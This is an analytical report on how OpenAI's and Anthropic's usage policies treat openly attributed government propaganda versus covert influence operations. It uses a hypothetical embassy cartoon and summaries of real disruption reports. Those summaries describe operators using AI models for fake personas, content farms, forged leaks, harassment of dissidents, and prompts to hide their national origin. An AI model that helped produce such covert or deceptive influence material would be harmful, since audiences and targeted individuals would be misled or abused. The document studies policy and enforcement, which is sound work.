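# Where AI usage policies should draw the line on openly attributed government propaganda

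## What is overt government propaganda, and how does it differ from covert influence?

Overt government propaganda is persuasive material that a state publishes under its own name or through an outlet openly identified as its own. Examples include an army recruitment film and an embassy's post mocking a foreign leader. A covert influence operation may use the same words and pictures, but it hides its source or its aims. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or video on request, has made both kinds cheaper to produce. Some leaders use it openly. Al Yafai (2026) reported in *Slopaganda Comes of Age* that President Trump has posted dozens of AI-made images and videos from his own account and the White House's.

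Companies that sell access to such models each publish a usage policy (also called an acceptable-use policy), which sets out what customers may do with the models. The rules on political influence in these policies are mostly deception rules, which forbid misleading people about who is speaking, whether AI made the material, or the facts, whatever the message. A government that puts its name on its propaganda is not misleading anyone about who is speaking.

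### White, grey and black propaganda

In everyday speech, "propaganda" implies lying. Jowett and O'Donnell (2015), in *Propaganda & Persuasion*, trace the word's bad reputation to 1622, when the Vatican founded a congregation to spread the Catholic faith and oppose Protestantism. They define propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape how people perceive, think and behave, in a way that serves the propagandist's purpose. This definition doesn't require falsehood. One of their examples is *The Battle of Midway*, which the director John Ford shot for the US Navy during the Second World War. Ford forbade his editor to use the word "propaganda" in his presence, and he had filmed the real battle for a source nobody was in doubt about. Jowett and O'Donnell still classify the film as propaganda because Ford built it to vilify the enemy and strengthen American resolve.

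Overt government propaganda is also called "white" propaganda, a term from an older military scheme. *A Syllabus of Psychological Warfare* (Linebarger, 1946), written for the US War Department, gives the scheme in its simplest form. White or overt propaganda comes plainly from a known source, while black or covert propaganda comes from a concealed or falsified one, such as a "freedom station" that one of the warring powers secretly runs. The distinction does not depend on whether the material is true or imitates something else. For example, an American leaflet of the First World War copied the layout of the German army's field postcard, so that a surrendering soldier could tick boxes to tell his family he was safe and eating beef and white bread. Linebarger declines to call it black because the Americans hid neither the source nor their intent.

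Later writers added grey, for material whose source is unclear, and many also made accuracy part of the scale. For Jowett and O'Donnell, white propaganda correctly identifies its source and tends to be accurate, black propaganda gives a false source and spreads lies, and grey falls somewhere in between. Two of their own grey cases show the problem with using one scale for both source and accuracy. In 1961 the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, denied that the United States had any part in the CIA-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Listeners knew whose station it was, but the statement was false. In 2003 eleven American newspapers printed identical letters about progress in rebuilding Iraq, each over a different soldier's name. The soldiers reporters reached had not written the letters, though they agreed with what they said.

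The broadcast identified its source truthfully but made a false statement, whereas the letters carried false signatures even though the supposed signers accepted what they said. A rule against hidden sources catches the letters but does little about the broadcast. Linebarger's version is therefore more useful for questions about attribution, because it uses "overt" and "covert" to describe the source and purpose, and accuracy must be tested separately.

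### Three kinds of openness

A speaker who uses AI can also choose whether to disclose that use. Source disclosure identifies who is speaking or paying, while AI disclosure indicates that a machine made or altered the content. Whether the content misleads people is a separate question from both.

Suppose the foreign ministry of an invented country, Norland, generates a clip ridiculing the president of neighbouring Sudmark as a clockwork general marching off the edge of a table. It posts the clip on its own account without mentioning AI, yet no viewer comes away with a false belief about the world. Next, the ministry generates a lifelike video of the president weeping as he orders a retreat. It posts this under its own name too, but many viewers will think the scene took place. Finally, it gives the clockwork clip, properly labelled as AI-made, to "Sudmark Mothers for Peace", a page it secretly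 runs. Viewers then know how the clip was made but not that it comes from a foreign state.

A law can require an account to disclose that it is automated without requiring it to disclose who runs it. California's "bot law" forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, but it exempts from liability anyone who discloses that the account is a bot. Norland's ministry could meet that condition without ever mentioning Norland.

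### Where the deception rule came from

AI companies inherited their approach from social media companies, which adopted it after the 2016 American election. *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017) described what Facebook had seen during that campaign. Outsiders stole private material, including from email accounts, put it on dedicated websites and created fake personas to draw attention to it, while a separate set of fake accounts pushed related themes. The paper defined "information operations" as action by governments or other organised groups to distort political sentiment, usually for strategic ends. A signed government broadcast could fit that definition, but Facebook proposed to act only on whether accounts were authentic and how they behaved, not on what they published.

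By 2018 Facebook had named its target "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. Gleicher (2019), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in a policy update, *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, that most of what such networks post is not provably false and would be acceptable political discourse if it came from authentic accounts. Judging messages one at a time would therefore miss most of the problem and catch a good deal of ordinary argument. Facebook said it acted on behaviour, "not based on who the actors behind it are or what they say".

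Facebook's practice never fully matched this principle. In April 2018 it removed pages belonging to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, solely because of who controlled them. In his 2019 update, Gleicher also promised the heaviest penalties for deceptive networks run by a government or from abroad, reasoning that deception is more worrying when a state's real-world power is behind it. Under that update, however, a government's involvement only raises the penalty for networks that are already deceptive.

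Meta, Facebook's parent company, has kept the core of this in its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which defines coordinated inauthentic behavior by two features: false identities are central to the operation, and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or to look authentic. Meta applies this rule "agnostic of content or ideology", but the same page has one clause aimed at openly attributed state speech. It bars governments that have imposed lasting blocks on social media from using their official departments, agencies and embassies to deny the use of force in an unlawful attack on another state's territory. The general rule doesn't cover an embassy posting under its own name, because the embassy isn't using a false identity, so Meta had to write a separate prohibition that specifies both the speaker and the forbidden statement.

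Critics have doubted that "inauthentic" is a neutral term. The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), argued that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree and that drawing the line is "far from a value-free judgment call". In CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, the researcher Shannon McGregor points out that political campaigns routinely ask supporters to coordinate their posts. Overt propaganda raises the same difficulty when, for example, a ministry signs its video and then has thousands of civil servants share it from personal accounts, which makes the apparent enthusiasm doubtful even though the source is disclosed.

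Platforms have mostly labelled openly state-run outlets rather than removing them. YouTube began labelling state-funded broadcasters in 2018, and by August 2020 it was labelling state and publicly funded outlets in 22 countries, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media* (2020). Facebook followed in June 2020, basing its labels on editorial control rather than on funding or ownership alone (Gleicher, *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*, 2020). An outlet could avoid the label by showing, among other things, that a statute protected its independence and that an outside assessment had found the statute was being followed. Facebook said it wanted readers to know when a government may be influencing their news.

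Platforms were stricter about paid promotion. Twitter stopped selling ads to state-controlled media in August 2019, after Chinese state outlets had paid to promote attacks on the Hong Kong protests, but it let state-controlled outlets keep posting. Facebook blocked ads from state-controlled media to people in the United States before the 2020 election, "out of an abundance of caution". Both companies restricted openly attributed propaganda without removing it, and neither measure depended on the speaker having deceived anyone.

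### Actors, behaviour, content

The best-known framework for classifying online deception comes from François (2019), *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, a working paper by a researcher then at the network-analysis firm Graphika. It sorts deception by whether the actor, the behaviour or the content reveals it. Manipulative actors knowingly run deceptive campaigns, as did the Russian military intelligence officers behind the fake hacker "Guccifer 2.0". Deceptive behaviour makes a few voices look like many, through techniques such as bot armies, paid engagement and troll farms. Harmful content is harmful because of the message itself, and ranges from health misinformation to doctored video. François observed that public debate in the United States had focused on actors, governments on content, and the technology industry on behaviour.

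Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reported that the transatlantic working group for which François wrote advised policy makers to concentrate on bad actors and deceptive behaviour rather than content, because much of what people call fake news may be protected speech in a democracy.

This framework gives little basis for objecting to Norland's signed clockwork general. François's definition of manipulative actors requires their campaigns to be covert, so a ministry posting under its seal doesn't qualify. If the ministry uses no bots or fake accounts, its behaviour isn't deceptive either. That leaves only content, the basis for action that the framework's sponsors most wanted companies and governments to avoid. AI companies have adopted much of this framework. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) presents its cases under the headings Actor, Behavior, Completions and Impact,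 where "completions" are the model's outputs.

The EU's diplomatic service draws the boundary differently. It tracks "foreign information manipulation and interference", which EEAS (2026) defines as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens political processes or values. The definition does not require concealment. The service classifies the channels involved as official state channels, state-controlled outlets, state-linked channels, or channels that merely show a systematic alignment with a state, according to its counter-disinformation project, EUvsDisinfo. About 90 percent of the roughly 3,000 channels it mapped for 2025 were covert. On this view, an official account can be the visible part of a larger operation, and the audience cannot learn about the rest from the account's attribution. That is a good reason to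 investigate what surrounds a signed post, but it does not make the post itself deceptive.

### Where a line can be enforced

Companies can enforce a rule against some kind of propaganda at three points. The model may refuse the request. The AI company may later ban the account after investigating how it was used. The platform that hosts the finished material may label it, limit its reach or take it down. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes how the company used refusals and bans against five operations and shared evidence with others in the industry. Its models repeatedly refused to write what the operators wanted, and some operators carelessly published the refusal messages on their own websites and social media.

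An AI company may not be able to tell from a request whether the output will be used openly or covertly. A request for a cartoon of a foreign president can read the same whether it comes from a ministry, a comedian or a troll farm, and any attribution appears only later, when somebody posts the cartoon. OpenAI concedes that it does not always know how its models' output is distributed. The hosting platform sees the account that posts the cartoon, but rarely the prompt used to make it.

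Covert operators sometimes reveal themselves in their prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users, very likely in Russia, who promoted a supposed expert institute based in Israel and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. A ministry that publishes openly has no reason to give such an instruction, but the absence of one doesn't prove that a ministry will publish under its own name. A model that must decide immediately will therefore have difficulty telling overt propaganda from covert, even when the company's rule depends on that difference.

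### The central question

That August 2026 report defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". A government that publishes AI-made ridicule of a rival under its own seal has revealed its identity. A state can sign a message and still disguise its intentions, but the purpose of plain mockery is usually obvious. If covert influence is wrong because of the concealment, it is unclear whether a company whose rules target deception has a principled reason to refuse a government that conceals nothing. The reason may have to come from elsewhere, such as the falsity of the content, the harm it does to the people it targets, or the power of the state that is speaking.

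## What do the companies' published rules forbid?

Neither OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, nor Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a rule against propaganda as such, and the word does not appear in either company's prohibitions. Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. OpenAI's text also does not contain the phrase "influence operations", although the company has published reports on covert ones since 2024. Both companies forbid deception and some kinds of mistreatment of individuals, and OpenAI also forbids large-scale political campaigning.

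Suppose Norland's embassy in Sudmark asks an AI model to draw Sudmark's president as a clockwork general marching off a table, then posts the drawing on its official account. The drawing carries the embassy's name, makes no factual claim, and couldn't be mistaken for a photograph. The table lists the clauses in the companies' rules that come closest to covering this case.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | The embassy's signed cartoon |
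|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or false source | Deceit and impersonation | Fake personas and outlets, concealed sponsorship, networks that hide a common source | Outside both |
| False content | Deceit | Misleading information about a person, entity or event | Outside both, unless it makes a false claim |
| Likeness of a real person | Use without consent that "could confuse authenticity" | Impersonation that misleads about origin; undisclosed synthetic media that seems to come from an official | Outside both, because it is plainly a drawing |
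| Treatment of individuals | Threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation | Shaming, humiliating, intimidating, bullying, harassing | Probably outside OpenAI's clause; inside Anthropic's if read literally |
| Campaigning | Scaled messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | No general ban | Inside OpenAI's rule only if the president is a candidate and the messaging is "scaled" |
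| Lobbying | Forbidden, without a definition | No general ban | Outside, unless it seeks to sway an official decision |
| Elections | Foreign or domestic interference; discouraging people from voting | Deception about candidates or voting, disruption, suppression of turnout | Outside, unless it deceives voters or keeps them from voting |
| Satire | No express exception | An exception inside the impersonation clause only | No protection from the humiliation clause |

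### Rules against hiding the speaker

OpenAI addresses hidden speakers only briefly. It bars customers from using its services to "manipulate or deceive people", with examples including "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". It defines none of these terms and does not mention fake accounts or secret sponsors. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI describes the same policies as prohibiting election interference, "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting) and "deception about the origin of AI-generated content". It also lists covert influence operations among the abuses its investigators look for. Its action against such operations therefore seems to rest on the general ban on deceit.

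The embassy complies whether "origin" refers to the speaker or to the AI that made the picture. It signed the cartoon and has not claimed that a human artist drew it. Some viewers may assume that one did, but OpenAI's usage policies contain no general duty to label pictures as AI-made.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* is far more specific. Under the heading "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity", it bars users from running fake personas, accounts or media outlets to mislead people about where content comes from. Users may not conceal who sponsors a message intended to sway the public or officials, or spread content through outlets that only look independent. They also may not plant disguised content for search engines and AI systems to use in their answers, or build or sell tools for such campaigns.

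Anthropic added this section partly because of how governments had used Claude. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had all used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's earlier rules already covered this conduct, but they were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section applies equally to political and commercial deception. A propaganda office breaks it by disguising who is speaking, as a restaurant does by writing its own reviews, but not by publishing work it signs.

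The section does help with the harder case of the ministry whose civil servants share its signed video from their personal accounts. Anthropic forbids misleading people about "how widely a view is held", but only where the user does it with fake personas, accounts or organisations, or by impersonating real ones. That ban doesn't cover the civil servants, who are real people using real accounts. The ban on concealed sponsorship fits better if the ministry tells them to present the posts as their own idea. The campaign would then break the rules, even though the signed video itself would not.

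Anthropic's guidance on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as posting online, is less clear. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids customers to "automate influence operations or coordinated inauthentic behavior", without the word "covert". The ban more plausibly covers only deceptive campaigns, because Anthropic presents its list of prohibitions as illustrations of its main policy, which is about such campaigns. But someone who read "influence operations" as broadly as the EU's diplomatic service defines foreign manipulation could apply the ban to an embassy whose agent posts a signed cartoon every morning. Adding "covert" before "influence operations" would rule out that reading.

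OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent of Meta's clause against embassies that deny an unlawful use of force. They leave openly attributed state propaganda to their general rules.

### False content and realistic likenesses

Both policies forbid falsehoods even when a government publishes them under its own name. Anthropic prohibits "deceptive or misleading information" about people, groups and events, whoever publishes it. This clause would cover the Voice of America's false denial about the Bay of Pigs. It would also cover Norland's lifelike video of the weeping president if viewers would think the scene was real.

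OpenAI has a separate rule for that video. Customers may not use a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Because the rule depends on what viewers might believe about the picture rather than on who posted it, Norland's seal doesn't make the video acceptable, though a prominent AI label might. The clockwork general needs no label because a drawing of a man with a key in his back cannot be confused with footage of him. OpenAI seems to accept this distinction elsewhere. It turns some election-related image requests into cartoons, which it says leaves room for "illustrations and social commentary".

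AI disclosure also matters in Anthropic's section on democratic processes. One clause covers content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet, and its examples include synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic". That clause clearly covers a cloned voice reading an invented resignation speech. It fits the weeping video less well, because the video shows the president without pretending that his office released it, but the broader clause on misleading information covers the video.

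Anthropic expressly protects satire only in its ban on impersonation. Users may not impersonate real people, or invent personas, to attribute content falsely or mislead audiences about its origin. Anthropic adds that this "does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had no such exception. It banned impersonation for false attribution "without consent or legal right", so a parodist without consent would have had to argue that they had a legal right.

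The exception has two limits that matter to a government. First, the user must disclose that the content is a joke. Disclosing who published it or that AI was used is not enough. If the embassy posts the invented resignation speech under its own seal, viewers learn that Norland published it but may still think the president gave it, perhaps supposing that Norland obtained a recording. Anthropic does not specify whether obvious absurdity counts as disclosure or whether the post needs a label.

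Second, the exception for satire covers only the clause in which it appears. The clockwork general impersonates nobody, so it doesn't need the exception, but the exception wouldn't protect it if it broke another clause. One such clause bans "conspiratorial narratives" that target a person, group or entity. Suppose the embassy draws the president as a puppet, with a foreign banker working the strings. Cartoonists have long used puppets to suggest that a politician serves somebody else, and Anthropic does not explain when that suggestion becomes a conspiracy theory. The guidance on agents also forbids them to impersonate individuals, "private or public", without those individuals' consent, and it does not repeat the exception for satire.

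### Ridicule of a named person

Only one Anthropic clause plainly describes what the embassy is doing. It forbids users to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". A cartoon of a president as a wind-up toy is an attempt to humiliate him. The clause makes no exception for public figures, satire or accurate criticism, and it applies whether or not the content is deceptive.

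The humiliation clause is also older than most of Anthropic's political rules. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already barred users from shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing individuals, and Anthropic has barely changed the wording since. The clause made little difference to political cartoons while Anthropic banned political advocacy in general. Anthropic has now withdrawn that ban, so the clause is its best textual basis for refusing to produce ridicule that a government publishes under its own name.

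The clause is not a very good basis because, read literally, it would forbid most political cartooning, including a Sudmark newspaper cartoonist's drawing of the president. It also sits under a heading about "cruel, abusive, or psychologically harmful conduct", next to rules on suicide, eating disorders and intimate images shared without consent. This suggests that Anthropic had in mind bullying that can hurt the victim personally. A president mocked in an embassy's cartoon is in a different position from a schoolchild whose classmates pass round a humiliating picture. The narrower reading also fits the company's stated wish to permit "legitimate political discourse", which is hard to imagine without ridicule of politicians.

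Under either reading, the clause doesn't mention governments. If Anthropic used it against the embassy but let the newspaper cartoonist draw the same picture, the company would need some other basis for treating them differently. The clause doesn't distinguish between speakers by their power, though one could argue that a state's mockery is more intimidating than a private citizen's, and the word "intimidate" does appear in the clause.

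Other Anthropic rules could apply depending on what a drawing shows, and they would apply equally to an embassy and an anonymous troll. If the embassy exaggerates the president's belly, it comes close to breaking a ban on shaming people for their body size or shape, although that ban appears in a clause about harmful ideals of body weight. If the joke depends on the president's religion or ethnic origin, the ban on discriminatory behaviour may apply. A picture of the president in a rifle's sights could count as promoting violence.

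OpenAI's nearest clause forbids "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". One cartoon of a head of state is a weak example of harassment, which usually suggests persistence or a campaign against a particular person. A stream of AI-made images aimed at the president's teenage daughter would be a much stronger example. Defamation generally requires a damaging false statement of fact, and the cartoon of the clockwork general contains none. If the embassy falsely added the caption "He emptied the pension fund", the cartoon could be defamatory even though the embassy had signed it. The signature would only make it easier to identify whom to sue.

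Local law could matter as well. Anthropic forbids uses that violate "applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", so a cartoon could break its policy in a country where insulting a foreign head of state is an offence. The limits on ridicule would then depend on the law where the user is, and some countries protect rulers from ridicule much more strictly than others.

### OpenAI's campaign-messaging rule

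OpenAI has one political rule that does not depend on concealment. Its usage policies prohibit "political campaigning", which a help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates for or against a candidate, political party or ballot measure. The messages can be text, audio or images, and the advocacy can be direct or implied. The rule applies to every user, including governments.

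OpenAI's campaigning rules apply whether or not a message names its source. Its prohibited examples include campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts and personalised ads, many of which openly carry a candidate's name. Customers may not use its models to choose which voters get which message or to run a campaign chatbot for the public. They also may not produce messages tailored to individuals or groups of voters, even if a person checks each one before it goes out. The examples also include fake endorsements and invented letters from voters, which the deception rules would forbid anyway.

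OpenAI still lets campaigns use its models for much of their work. Staff can prepare internal briefings, analyse polls and plan events, and candidates can get help with slogans and with speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI says campaigns should ask themselves whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. It doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", so a user who wants ten posts can't tell whether that is allowed.

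Whether the rule applies to the Norland embassy's cartoon depends heavily on timing. In an ordinary year the president is not running for office, so it does not apply. A month before an election in which he is a candidate, the cartoon might count as implied advocacy against him. Even then, one drawing that a press officer posts by hand is probably not "scaled", but two hundred variants for different regions of Sudmark almost certainly are. OpenAI would have a clear reason to refuse those variants even though each carries the embassy's seal.

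The subject of the message matters just as much. Suppose Norland is blockading Sudmark's ports and wants a thousand signed posts a day defending the blockade. The campaign rule does not cover these posts, because they concern a policy rather than a candidate, party or ballot measure. It would cover separate emails to dog owners and cyclists from a candidate for Sudmark's smallest town council. It would also cover Norland's posts if Sudmark held a referendum on whether to accept Norland's terms. Most wartime or diplomatic propaganda falls outside the rule because it does not try to influence a vote.

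Two related prohibitions might fill part of the gap. OpenAI forbids "lobbying", but its usage policies do not define the word and the help page defines only campaigning. Much of an embassy's work is persuading officials of the host country, so a broad definition would cover a lot of routine diplomacy. A mass mailing to Sudmark's legislators about a tariff bill looks like lobbying, but a cartoon for the general public does not unless the embassy is using it to seek a particular official decision.

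OpenAI also forbids "foreign or domestic election interference". When it describes how it enforces the rule, it refers to people who try to interfere with the election process, discourage participation or mislead others about where content came from. A foreign embassy that mocks a candidate under its own name does none of these, even shortly before polling day, unless it suggests that voting is pointless or gives the wrong date for the election.

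OpenAI says its campaign rule is meant to give people and institutions "more time to adapt to AI". Its election statement adds that governments, campaigns and companies are still working out norms for AI in politics. This is a reason for caution about the speed and volume of honest messages as well as dishonest ones. It also sounds temporary, though OpenAI has set no end date. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* has the same wording on campaigning, lobbying and election interference. The company's summary of its October 2026 changes does not mention politics.

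### How Anthropic withdrew its ban on advocacy

Anthropic once had a much broader rule than OpenAI's. Its 2023 policy barred businesses from using the company's products for political campaigning and for "political advocacy or lobbying". The rule appeared in a list of prohibited business uses, so it did not clearly apply to private individuals, and an embassy could have argued that it was not a business.

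The June 2024 version removed that doubt by applying the ban to everyone. Anthropic told users not to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It also banned lobbying, including efforts to sway public opinion on specific legislation or policies. If the embassy's cartoon expressed a view of the president's policies, it would have broken the ban by promoting a political position, even with Norland's signature on it. The ban also covered a charity's leaflet on river pollution and a pensioner's letter to the editor about bus fares.

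Anthropic narrowed the rule in September 2025. *Usage policy update* (2025) defended the old approach as appropriate "given the unknown risks of AI-generated content" to democratic processes, but users had complained that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company said it would now prohibit deceptive uses, uses that disrupted democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting. It allowed ordinary advocacy and continued to prohibit lobbying only when it relied on false or fabricated information.

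The ban on targeting lasted a little over a year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the 2025 and 2026 versions and found that Anthropic had dropped its rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Anthropic had earlier treated such targeting as invasive, an objection that can apply even when everyone knows the source of a message. Its remaining restrictions on political messages mostly concern deception, intimidation and disruption of the vote.

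Norland could ask Claude for one version of its cartoon for pensioners in Sudmark and another for conscripts there, each carrying the embassy's name. Anthropic's privacy and surveillance rules would still restrict how Norland gathered information about individuals, but Anthropic has no general ban on tailoring the message. OpenAI would forbid the same tailoring if the president were a candidate and the campaign were large enough.

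Rijo also points to a smaller change. In November 2026, Anthropic removed automatically generated content for publication from its list of high-risk uses, which require human review and disclosure that AI was involved. That category covered media and journalism, so it was more likely to affect a state broadcaster than an embassy. Anthropic still requires chatbots that talk to the public to identify themselves as AI, and it forbids mass automated calls and messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. Neither rule requires the clockwork general to be labelled as AI-generated.

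Anthropic's testing reflects its new position. *An update on our election safeguards* describes a set of 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half legitimate. Creating campaign content counts as legitimate, so Anthropic would treat a refusal by Claude as a fault. OpenAI also allows some help with campaigning, such as drafting speeches, but the two companies' rules have diverged on openly partisan material produced in bulk.

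Few people seem to ask for things that break Anthropic's election rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating those rules made up about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations from a single week. This figure gives little idea of what governments ask for, because it comes from the consumer app, and a ministry with a large propaganda budget could easily generate its material through Anthropic's developer platform instead.

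### Persuasion, manipulation and the companies' discretion

Besides its usage policies, which govern customers, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's election statement summarises the part on political conversations, saying that ChatGPT should be "objective by default, with the user in control". The model should not manipulate users, or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to push them in a particular direction.

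This principle protects the user from the model. Here the user is the press officer at Norland's embassy, who asked for the cartoon and knows it is one-sided. The people the embassy hopes to influence are not in the conversation. A default of objectivity is a good reason for ChatGPT not to slip mockery of the president into an answer about Sudmark's economy, but a much weaker reason to refuse someone who openly asks for mockery.

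The usage policies protect outside audiences from manipulation, but in loose terms. OpenAI bans using its services to "manipulate or deceive people", which implies that manipulation can happen without deception. Some critics would call all propaganda manipulative. If OpenAI took that view, it could refuse the embassy's cartoon, but it would then have trouble explaining why it allows advertising copy or campaign speeches. Anthropic's narrower rule forbids products and services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's ability to make decisions. The cartoon seems to fall outside that rule, because a viewer who laughs at a clockwork president can still decide what to think of him.

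Both companies keep some room to act where their rules are vague. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, and it offers an appeal. Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation. As Rijo notes, it may now act when it suspects one, although it has added warnings and limits on use as milder penalties. Both also have separate arrangements for some government work. OpenAI requires approval for national security and intelligence uses, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions by contract for certain government customers.

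Anthropic's safeguards may block some outputs when a user requests them, but the company says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. If Claude declined to draw the clockwork general, the embassy would not necessarily have broken any rule by asking.

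## What have AI companies banned or refused in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic have banned people who worked for state broadcasters and propaganda offices. But in the cases they have described in detail, neither banned anyone only for making propaganda that a government published under its own name. The users nearly always hid who was behind the material, and many also forged documents, invented accusations or harassed dissidents.

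An account ban removes a user rather than a single piece of work. If Norland's press office used one account to draw signed cartoons and to write comments from fake Sudmark pensioners, a ban would end both. To learn anything about openly attributed propaganda from these bans, one has to ask what the company could still have objected to if the state had signed everything.

### Cartoons of President Trump

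The nearest real case to the clockwork general appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT for political cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They wanted the cartoons to show only President Trump and leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. ChatGPT drew them, and they appeared on X under accounts that were probably fake. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism. OpenAI couldn't tell which institution the users worked for, although their vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system.

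The same report describes a second group, who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and asked for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They took their facts from a real regional newspaper's coverage of a power-grid auction, and their accounts posted the results beside links to genuine news stories.

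OpenAI objected that the operators had joined a legitimate American debate "while hiding who they were and what motivated them". That objection would not apply if a Chinese embassy posted the Trump cartoons on its official account. The embassy could publish the comic strip as China's opinion of American energy policy, but it could not pose as an American family struggling with its bills.

Some of the groups' other work would be just as objectionable if it were openly attributed. The tariff group wrote comments claiming that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion", and both groups harassed Chinese critics of the government. ChatGPT refused at least one such request. When the data-centre group asked for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", the model would not write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

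OpenAI reported no such refusal for the cartoons of Trump and did not explain the difference. The reason may be that a dissident has much more to fear from a state's abuse than a president does. The refusal seems to have depended on the target and tone of the comments, so it would presumably also apply to an insult signed by the Chinese government.

### Brands that hide a sponsor

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar (Russian for "fisherman"), a network of Russian origin whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Some of the ChatGPT output appeared on Rybar's website and on accounts that carried its brand, though a brand name tells readers little if they don't know who is behind it. One user also made promotional videos for the brand with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

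The users supplied other material to X and Telegram accounts that did not declare any link to Rybar. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. OpenAI called the ChatGPT activity a "content farm" for these accounts and listed the case as a covert influence operation.

OpenAI did not say whether it would have banned users who wrote only the branded posts. Readers knew those posts came from Rybar, so the complaint about undeclared accounts doesn't apply. They may not have known who, if anyone, directed Rybar, but OpenAI described the network only as Russian in origin and did not call it part of the state.

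The ban would probably stand anyway because of the main user's other requests. This person asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with a network of local agents. Other prompts outlined a campaign in Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI forbids election interference even when a government admits to it.

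Users in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli think tank. Some of the promotional posts carried the institute's name and logo, while others seemed to come from ordinary readers. The branded posts named the institute correctly but misrepresented what it was. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's listed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration governance carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

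The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good and Western countries look bad. Russia's foreign ministry could publish such an index under its own name, and readers would recognise it as self-promotion, but the misattributed articles would be deceptive no matter who published them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes another Russian front. Antoniuk (2026) explained in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the "Social Research Center" claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people who seem to have done honest research without knowing that they worked for Russians. Much of what the center published was their own work rather than AI text. The operators also used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. Huo (2026) wrote in *OpenAI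 caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these reports contained information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

If Russia had paid for the research openly, OpenAI's complaint about it would no longer have applied. But the operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. Even if a Russian embassy published these on its website, they would deceive readers who took them for real leaks.

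The October report also covers an Iranian operation that used invented journalists to place articles in news outlets. Editors could not consider the true source when deciding whether to print the articles, as they could if an Iranian ambassador offered the same arguments under his own name.

### Jokes, smears and a refused plan

A Philippine case shows that an AI company may have little left to object to once the speaker is known. In 2025 Comm&Sense, a marketing company, used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments praising President Bongbong Marcos or criticising Vice-President Sara Duterte. Some called Duterte "Princess Fiona", possibly after the *Shrek* character. According to OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025), dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran. Others appeared on Facebook under mainstream news reports.

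OpenAI acted against the deceptive commenting and did not object to the nickname. It did not establish that President Marcos's office was the client. If the office had made the joke once on its official page, OpenAI would have had no covert operation to ban.

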